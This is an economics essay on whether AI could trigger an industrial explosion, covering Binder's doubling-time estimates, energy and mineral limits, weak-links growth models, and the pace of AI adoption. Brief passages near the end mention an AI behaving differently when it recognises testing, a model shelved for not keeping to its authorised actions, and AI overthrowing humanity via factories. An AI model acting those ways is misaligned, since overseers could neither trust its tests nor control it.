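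A toy economy with two industries shows how this works. It has one kind of machine, which never wears out. Each machine can either build two new machines a year, using a tonne of steel for each, or make two tonnes of steel a year. With 100 machines, the economy grows fastest if 50 do each job. They make 100 tonnes of steel and 100 new machines, so the economy doubles in a year. If 70 machines built machines and only 30 made steel, there would be enough steel for just 60 new ones.

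If the ore gets worse and a machine can make only one tonne of steel a year, growth is fastest when two thirds of the machines make steel. The economy then grows by 67% a year. Steelmaking has become half as productive, but growth has fallen by only a third. If instead the ore stays good but half of the machines make consumer goods, growth falls to 50% a year and doubling takes about 20 months. This is also Binder's figure for a real economy that reinvests half of its output.

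The next table converts the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* into doubling times. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Today's factory hours | Day and night, with maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
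| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some consumption, as in a standard model of saving | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between the last two columns. He got similar results from cruder data for other rich countries, so the answer isn't specific to America.

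In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output tables, used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was right to within a couple of percentage points. But Binder applies them to an economy unlike any that has existed. Machinery is about 1% of US output today and would be 17% in his fastest-growing mix. The economist Matt Clancy, in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, doubts that growth models can extrapolate so far beyond historical experience, because simplifications that are harmless in normal times may stop being harmless.

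### Why growth would start slowly

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth. Suppose 80 of the toy economy's 100 machines make consumer goods and can't do anything else. The other 20, divided equally between steel and machine-building, double in number every year.

| Year | Machines that make steel or machines | Machines that make consumer goods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
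| 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 3 | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| 4 | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The total first doubles in about 2.6 years, then again in only 1.4. When Binder models the same process for 71 real industries, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Generation grows slowly because power stations need a lot of capital and the economy already has so many of them. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

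People might not feel better off in the first years, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, making physical goods more expensive. Binder thinks factories might even employ more people for a while.

The last two rows of the earlier table assume that new equipment waits an average of one month before it starts work and new buildings wait six months. These assumptions may be optimistic, since buyers wait about two and a half years for large transformers. However, much of that wait is due to a queue, which more transformer factories would shorten. Even if buildings waited two years and equipment six months, Binder's economy could double in about 18 months, not accounting for costlier mining.

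### Robots, know-how and better methods

All these figures assume that AI-controlled robots can replace factory workers, which today's robots can do only for some tasks. The robots don't have to be cheap, though. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects, factories running day and night would double in about 18 months instead of 11.

Input-output tables show what a factory buys, but they leave out much of what its workers know. Around 2000 the United States decided to resume making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, about a decade after production had stopped. Many of the people who had made it were gone, and for years engineers couldn't reproduce it. They eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity that nobody had known was important and that modern cleaning methods removed. An automated industry might have to rediscover many details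 like this. But once one robot had learned a process, every other factory could use its software, so missing know-how would delay the first factory much more than later ones.

Computer chips could be a harder case, because they depend on a few very complicated machines. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argued that chips would need only a small part of the economy's capital, and that the industry could make up for long waits by building more capacity. But he admitted that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in his data.

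His estimate is cautious in other ways. It keeps the methods of 2017, which engineers designed around human workers. An automated factory wouldn't need a canteen or a car park. When *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves out capital that exists only to serve workers, the doubling time falls from 11 months to about 7.

Production costs also tend to fall as an industry produces more. Based on how quickly this happened in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the three after that three months each. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit within six years, so something would have to stop the process before then.

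### Energy, minerals and land

Energy is the clearest physical limit. Today's solar panels take about a year to produce as much energy as it took to make them, a period called the energy payback time. A set of panels could therefore supply enough energy in its first year to build a second set. Because the new panels would also supply energy for making more as soon as they were running, the number of panels could double in about eight months. An economy that ran on such panels couldn't keep growing faster than that, even if nothing else limited its growth.

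Fossil fuels would allow faster growth but do enormous damage. If carbon dioxide emissions doubled every year from today's roughly 40 billion tonnes, the next five years would add about as much as humanity has emitted since 1850. Binder estimates that switching entirely to solar or nuclear power would raise the minimum doubling time from about 11 months to 17 or 18, not counting delays. His solar figure assumes only four hours of battery storage, which he agrees isn't enough.

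The series also describes a solar power system designed to copy itself quickly. Its panels would be thin and last one year instead of 25, since a fast-growing industry would soon have far more new panels than old ones. The whole system, including batteries, 1,000 km of power lines and the factories that make everything, could double in about 16 days. Binder developed the design with the help of an AI model. It exists only on paper and uses a type of panel that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Even if it worked, the industries that make robots and chips might double much more slowly.

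Minerals matter less than one might expect, because mining is only about 1% of output and iron is plentiful. The table gives Binder's estimates of when various resources would run short and lists some ways around each shortage.

| Resource | When it would run short | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | Before the economy is four or five times as large | Gas, coal or electricity |
| Natural gas | When the economy is eight to ten times as large | Electricity |
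| Copper | When the economy is about ten times as large | Aluminium wires |
| Caesium and iodine for the new panels | At about five times the world's present energy use | Other panel designs, iodine from seawater |
| Land for solar panels | At about 330 times present energy use, with panels on all land | Panels at sea or in space |

Copper could limit growth because miners would have to use ever poorer ores. In ores with less than roughly 0.1% copper, the metal no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it could take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy.

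Land could limit growth sooner than the last row suggests, because people would presumably want to keep most of it for other purposes. Solar panels on a tenth of the world's land would supply about 33 times the energy used today, which is only five doublings. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that limit in five years. Further growth would then require producing more with each unit of energy.

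### Would people want it, and could they refuse?

At first, demand for more output would come from people who want a higher standard of living. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. After that, demand would have to come from something else, such as an arms race or enormous building projects.

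Many people might not want an industrial explosion. Binder expects regulation to slow it, but he doubts that anyone could prevent it for long. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to another. If the United States gave them up, China could gain a much larger industrial base, and if both countries agreed to stop, they would still have to restrain everyone else. A country that held back would also fall further behind over time. If two countries started level and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

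Binder may underestimate how easily a few governments could cooperate at first. Robots need chips, and production of the most advanced chips depends on ASML and a handful of other companies. A small group of countries could therefore deny advanced AI hardware to others for some years, though probably not forever.

An Effective Altruism Forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the tables can't show whether voters would accept a new power station every week.

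### Why smaller machines might copy themselves faster

Small machines can process their own weight in material faster than large ones. At a speed of one metre per second, an arm one metre long takes a second to sweep its own length, while an arm a millionth of a metre long takes a millionth of a second. If each arm moves the same fraction of its own weight with each stroke, the small one handles its own weight in a millionth of the time.

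Living things follow a similar pattern. Some bacteria double their numbers in hours or less, and fruit flies can do so in about a day in ideal conditions, while rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use these animals to argue that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. If a machine the size of a bacterium could double every hour, fifty doublings would produce about a kilogram of machines in about two days.

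But bacteria make only more bacteria. *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that fast-growing algae can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances, so they couldn't power an economy. The supply of energy and raw materials would also limit molecular machines, as it limits factories.

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of machines that build things molecule by molecule in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* that such machines were impossible. He wrote that a machine would need to hold many atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and that its fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let the atoms go.

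Drexler replied that his machines wouldn't have fingers of this kind. They would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as the ribosomes in cells do when they assemble proteins. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that water-based chemistry can't make steel or silicon chips. Drexler's designs were for dry machines, which Smalley thought couldn't control reactions well enough.

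Neither of them settled the matter. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats living things as marvels of engineering at this scale. Molecular machines can copy themselves, as living things do, but it doesn't follow that they can make the hard, dry materials that industry uses. Also in 2003, researchers in Japan used a sharp tip to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others in their place, so mechanical control of atoms is possible. But moving a gram of silicon at one atom a second would take hundreds of trillions of years. In a 2006 review, the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such manufacturing might become. A superintelligence might find out, but a third stage is much more speculative than automated factories.

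### Military and political power

Leontief's tables interested military planners because they showed how quickly industry could switch to making weapons. Binder thinks an automated economy would outproduce any rival in weapons, from shells to drones, and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A country with few people but plenty of raw materials could then become a great military power.

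He writes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. This would be true only after both countries had reached that growth rate. In the toy economy, a country that started two years earlier would have 1.6 times as many machines as its rival when the rival began, and 2.5 times as many two years later. More factories also wouldn't necessarily protect a country from nuclear weapons, which even North Korea's small economy can produce.

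The country that leads in AI might not lead in industry. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that China and the Gulf states would play a larger part if growth depended on the whole industrial base, because they have strong industry and more permissive rules. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a fast industrial explosion could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, since many of the ways it might do so involve controlling new factories and machines.

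Binder also worries that citizens could lose power within their own countries. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gives citizens some power over their rulers. If machines produced the revenue and did the fighting, every country could become like a state that lives on oil money, whose rulers can often ignore the public. Oil hasn't had this effect everywhere. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one, which suggests that the institutions a country has before the machines arrive matter a lot.

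## From separate gains to economic growth: weak links or an explosion

If AI made research, factories and logistics several times as productive, the whole economy might still grow only a little faster, because people would do the remaining essential work at their old pace. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, calculate that US growth would reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continued as it has since 1950. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they do in the computer industry, growth would explode around 2060. Mathematically, an explosion means that income becomes infinite by a certain date, but in practice something would run out first.

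In a rival model, growth explodes within six years. The models share much of their mathematics and differ mostly in how soon machines take over the last tasks that need people. So far, AI has increased how much work people do more than how much they finish.

### What unlimited output of a few tasks is worth

Jones and Tonetti first consider what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and everything else stayed the same. If those tasks earn a share s of all income, the weak-links formula given earlier implies that total output is multiplied by

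(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When the elasticity σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so unlimited output from tasks that earn 5% of income multiplies total output by 1/(1 − 0.05), a gain of about 5%. The table shows how the gain changes with the elasticity. Its last column uses Jones and Tonetti's assumption that cognitive work earns about a third of all income.

| Elasticity | Gain from tasks earning 5% of income | Gain from all cognitive work |
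|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 238% |

Even a 50% gain would happen only once. At 2% a year, the economy grows by about that much every 20 years anyway. Faster growth for decades requires machines to keep taking over new tasks.

### How much past growth came from automation

Firms switch a task from a worker to a machine when the machine becomes slightly cheaper, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Suppose a weld costs $10 whether a worker or a machine does it. If the machine's productivity grows by 3.6% a year and the worker's stays the same, the machine's weld will cost about $7 after ten years.

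Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in private US businesses have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950. Machines and other capital earned about 35% of income, so their faster improvement added 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 points, to growth each year. Everything else subtracted about 0.1 points, leaving 1.2% annual growth in total factor productivity, the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

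They then calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept getting better at their existing ones. Productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. The automated tasks would have become so cheap that they made up almost none of the economy's costs, and improving them further would have achieved very little.

This result depends on knowing what share of tasks machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over time. It estimated that machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In their January 2026 draft, they called this method the key "weak link" in their results.

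If automation really happened at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, machines might have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and the method could no longer show that automation mattered much. The result also depends on the elasticity. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the share of growth attributed to automation from 87% to 57%, while raising it to 0.5 gives 134%, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without further automation. The headline estimate has also changed. The January draft attributed essentially all of the growth to automation, while a summary of a February webinar, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put the share at around half, perhaps by a different definition.

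### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. In their model, automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and research improves the machines, which can then take over more tasks.

If machines improve at the rate they have in private business, this feedback is slow. Growth reaches 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

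Whether growth can explode depends on a number called Φ (phi). Each extra 1% of output pays for research that eventually raises output per person by Φ percent. If Φ is below one, each round of feedback is smaller than the last and the process settles down. If it is above one, each round is larger. With the elasticity at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ roughly as

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × x) / 3%

Here x is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, and 3% is the economy's total growth rate. In private business x is 1.7%, so Φ is just under one. For computers x is 4%, and Φ is about two.

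Φ equals one when x is 1.75%, barely above the estimate for private business. A small error by ChatGPT could therefore change whether growth in this model eventually explodes. The difference would matter little to anyone alive today, because growth accelerates very slowly when Φ is close to one.

Long-run growth also depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3% of all tasks, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve, but if machines can do everything, growth explodes. When automation continues at its historical pace, the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so we can't tell from present growth rates which one the economy is on.

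The dates are very uncertain. In the computer scenario, growth starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the actual US rate. Charles Jones's slides from May 2026 show growth reaching 13% by 2040, up from nearly 10% in the March paper. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that the later version also uses a lower elasticity of 0.2.

### Models in which growth explodes

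Full automation can speed up growth because adding machines no longer requires adding workers. Suppose machines do all the work, each $1 of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, the economy reinvests 20% of its output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 11%. If it doubles again, growth rises to 27%. Reinvesting all output would give 35% even with the original technology, which helps explain how Binder's automated industry could double about once a year using existing methods.

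Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this kind of economy in 2017. If machines do all production but technology improves at a steady rate, growth keeps rising without ever becoming infinite. If machines also do all the research, their growing numbers improve technology faster and faster, and income can become infinite by a certain date, even if new ideas get harder to find. But essential tasks that people still have to do can hold growth down. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews many such models and finds that fully automating production would have dramatic effects even without automated research.

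Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, show that growth can explode before machines do everything. In their model, several research sectors help one another. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help programmers write software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors is enough for growth to explode within six years.

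*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how to add up such effects. Suppose that software that is 1% better makes AI 0.8% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable produces 0.5% more software improvements. This feedback loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Better software may also directly make further improvements easier to find. If that effect also has a strength of 0.4, the total is 0.8, and software improves by a smaller percentage each year unless someone adds more researchers or chips. If the 0.5 rose to 1, the total would be 1.2, and progress would speed up by itself.

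Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress isn't speeding up by itself yet. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For progress to speed up by itself, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since companies began using coding agents, each point seems to have added about 9%. The 9% figure relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and it has been rising.

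A loop that includes chips is slower but may be stronger. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain the acceleration, 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for producing more chips, though that would mean waiting for new factories. These probabilities are the authors' judgements.

Epoch AI, a research institute, published another model, GATE, in 2025. Users choose how much computing power AI needs to do a given share of all tasks. The model then calculates how much investors would spend on chips and how fast tasks would be automated. More spending makes AI more capable, and the extra output pays for more chips. Growth accelerates sharply if this cycle raises computing power above the level needed for nearly every task. The result depends heavily on the level the user chooses, and nobody knows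 the correct one.

| Model | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Machines eventually do every task, or Φ is above one and the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | Machines do all the tasks in both production and research |
| Davidson and colleagues | Feedback between research sectors and from higher output outweighs the difficulty of finding ideas |
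| GATE | Investment in computing power makes AI able to do nearly every task |

Automating more research might also change the kind of ideas it produces. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that choose between small improvements and risky breakthroughs. AI makes breakthroughs easier, but it also helps rivals replace a new product sooner. Once AI does enough of the research, companies may prefer small improvements. Overall progress can still speed up in this model, because the small improvements come more often.

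### Binder's reply to weak links

Binder doubts that a few leftover human tasks would prevent an industrial explosion. He argues that if people had to do only one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could all move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour.

To compare this with Jones and Tonetti's model, suppose that labour is the only cost today, that people spend a twentieth of their working time on tasks AI can't do, and that machines supply everything else without limit. Output could then grow this many times over:

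| Elasticity | Freed workers don't move | All freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

Binder's 20 is the top right figure. It is based on a cautious assumption about the elasticity, that nothing can make up for the human task, and an optimistic one about how easily people can change jobs.

Many of the freed workers might lack the skills for the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and calming a confused dementia patient at night. If only a fifth of the freed workers could learn such tasks, the 20-fold limit would fall to 4.8-fold. AI could train people and guide them while they worked, which would raise the limit again.

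Location could also matter, because the last human task may be a small part of every job instead of a separate occupation. If each factory needed a mechanic for a twentieth of an eight-hour shift, or 24 minutes, one mechanic could look after 20 factories that stood side by side, but only ten if each trip between them took another 24 minutes. If breakdowns came at random, she would also be idle for part of the day, or some factories would be stopped until she arrived.

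High wages would encourage people to move and train. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Charles Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and they earn more, since reading scans is only part of the job. But people who became much richer might choose to work less. If everyone halved their hours, Binder's limit would be ten.

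Growing 20-fold takes about 4.3 doublings. At one doubling a year, companies would have just over four years to automate the last tasks before labour ran short. If only a fifth of workers could move, companies would have a little over two years. Binder's reply is therefore a good argument that a few human tasks wouldn't prevent a boom from starting, but a weaker argument that the boom would continue, because the hardest tasks would be left until last.

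Bayesian Investor goes further and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In this forecast, robots as capable as a typical worker arrive around 2030, and energy rather than labour then limits growth. As the post notes, Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. But the forecast depends on robots becoming much better within a few years.

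### How quickly companies adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that the speed of adoption will determine how quickly AI affects the economy. They treat inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people to use the product well as separate steps. They expect the last step to take decades, as it did with electricity, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They point out that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

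Even economists who expect no explosion differ widely in their forecasts for the near future. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that companies could profitably automate roughly 5% of tasks within ten years, at an average cost saving of roughly 14%. He multiplied the two to get a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and got 0.7 points a year, about ten times as much. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect assumes AI will stay as it was in 2023.

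Binder accepts that adoption could delay an industrial explosion by a few years. He expects AI that can do everything a worker does to spread faster than cars or trains did, because hiring it would be like hiring skilled staff. That seems plausible for work on a computer. A company would still have to give the AI access to its systems, check its work and decide who is liable for its mistakes. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) assumes that AI could do 60% of tasks and that obstacles like these would keep companies from using it for a fifth of those. On those assumptions, people would still do 52% of tasks, which in a weak-links economy would matter more than the 48% done by AI.

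Programming gives some of the best evidence, because companies adopted AI there early. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. By Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times as fast would speed up releases by 30% if coding had taken up about 36% of the work. The rest might include deciding what to build, testing it and fixing problems. Downloads didn't rise to match, so the extra releases may have been worth less to users.

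Scientists' publications show a similar pattern. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hao and others, which found that natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5%. Productive scientists may be quicker to try new tools, so AI probably didn't cause the whole difference.

More companies are using AI, but few seem to have transformed their business with it. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to a Census Bureau survey published in August 2026. At that rate, it would reach 90% after about 11 years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

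These numbers fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than the idea that an explosion has already begun. They are weak evidence about AGI, though, because companies are still using AI that needs a lot of help.

### Supervision

Someone usually has to check AI's work, and this can become a weak link too. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, one person can check only as much work as ten people could do, however fast the AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

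If mistakes are minor and easy to correct, companies need to check only a sample. Rare, serious failures are harder to rule out. A company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Even then, a superintelligence that recognised that it was being tested might behave differently in real use.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. A model can therefore be capable enough to sell and still add nothing to the economy if its developer can't trust it enough to release it.

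Other AI systems could do some of the checking, but systems trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes. This happened with the language models in the beer game, so taking the most common of many answers didn't help. Careful supervision will probably remain worthwhile even if it slows growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because an attacker who breaks one essential link can stop the whole chain.

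### Physical output, GDP and welfare

Binder forecasts physical output and doesn't try to convert it into gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. Prices would change so much that the conversion could be very misleading.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of factory goods and 100 hours of nursing care, each worth $1. Robots then raise the output of goods 100-fold, while nursing stays the same. At the old prices, GDP rises from $200 to $10,100, about 50-fold. But with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, goods become so plentiful that a unit is worth a ten-thousandth as much as an hour of care. At the new prices, GDP rises by 1%. Statisticians regularly update the prices they use, so if the change were gradual, they would report that GDP had roughly doubled. An industrial explosion could therefore coincide with modest economic growth.

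Welfare can diverge from both. Binder's fastest-growing economy reinvests everything it makes, so people get nothing until they start consuming some of the output. GDP counts warships but leaves out free time, and it may fall when a cheap pill replaces years of expensive hospital treatment.

Total income doesn't show who receives it either. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines eventually do everything, capital owners' share of income rises to 100%. If people always have to do a few essential tasks, that share falls to zero and workers receive everything. Many people live mainly on their wages, so an explosion could leave them worse off than slower growth would, unless governments redistributed the income or people owned shares in the machines.

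### What the two camps assume

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the forecasts to weak links. Whether weak links hold growth back depends on several questions nobody can answer yet.

| Question | Answer that leads to slow growth | Answer that leads to fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| How will AI take over work? | One task after another, as earlier machines did | Most tasks at about the same time, because one system can learn them all |
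| Will some essential tasks need people for decades? | Yes | No |
| Can freed workers do the remaining tasks? | Few can | Most can |
| Will AI speed up research faster than new ideas get harder to find? | No | Yes |
| How will companies take on AI? | By slowly reorganising around it | Almost as easily as they hire staff |
| Will people trust AI to work unsupervised? | Only after years of testing | Soon |

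The share of income that goes to computers could give an early sign of which answers are right. It falls when better machines make already automated tasks cheaper, and rises when machines take on new tasks. The share has been falling. If it instead rose steadily for years, AI would probably be taking over new tasks faster than it was making the already automated ones cheaper. Spending on data centres is a poorer guide, because investors may be paying for income that never arrives.
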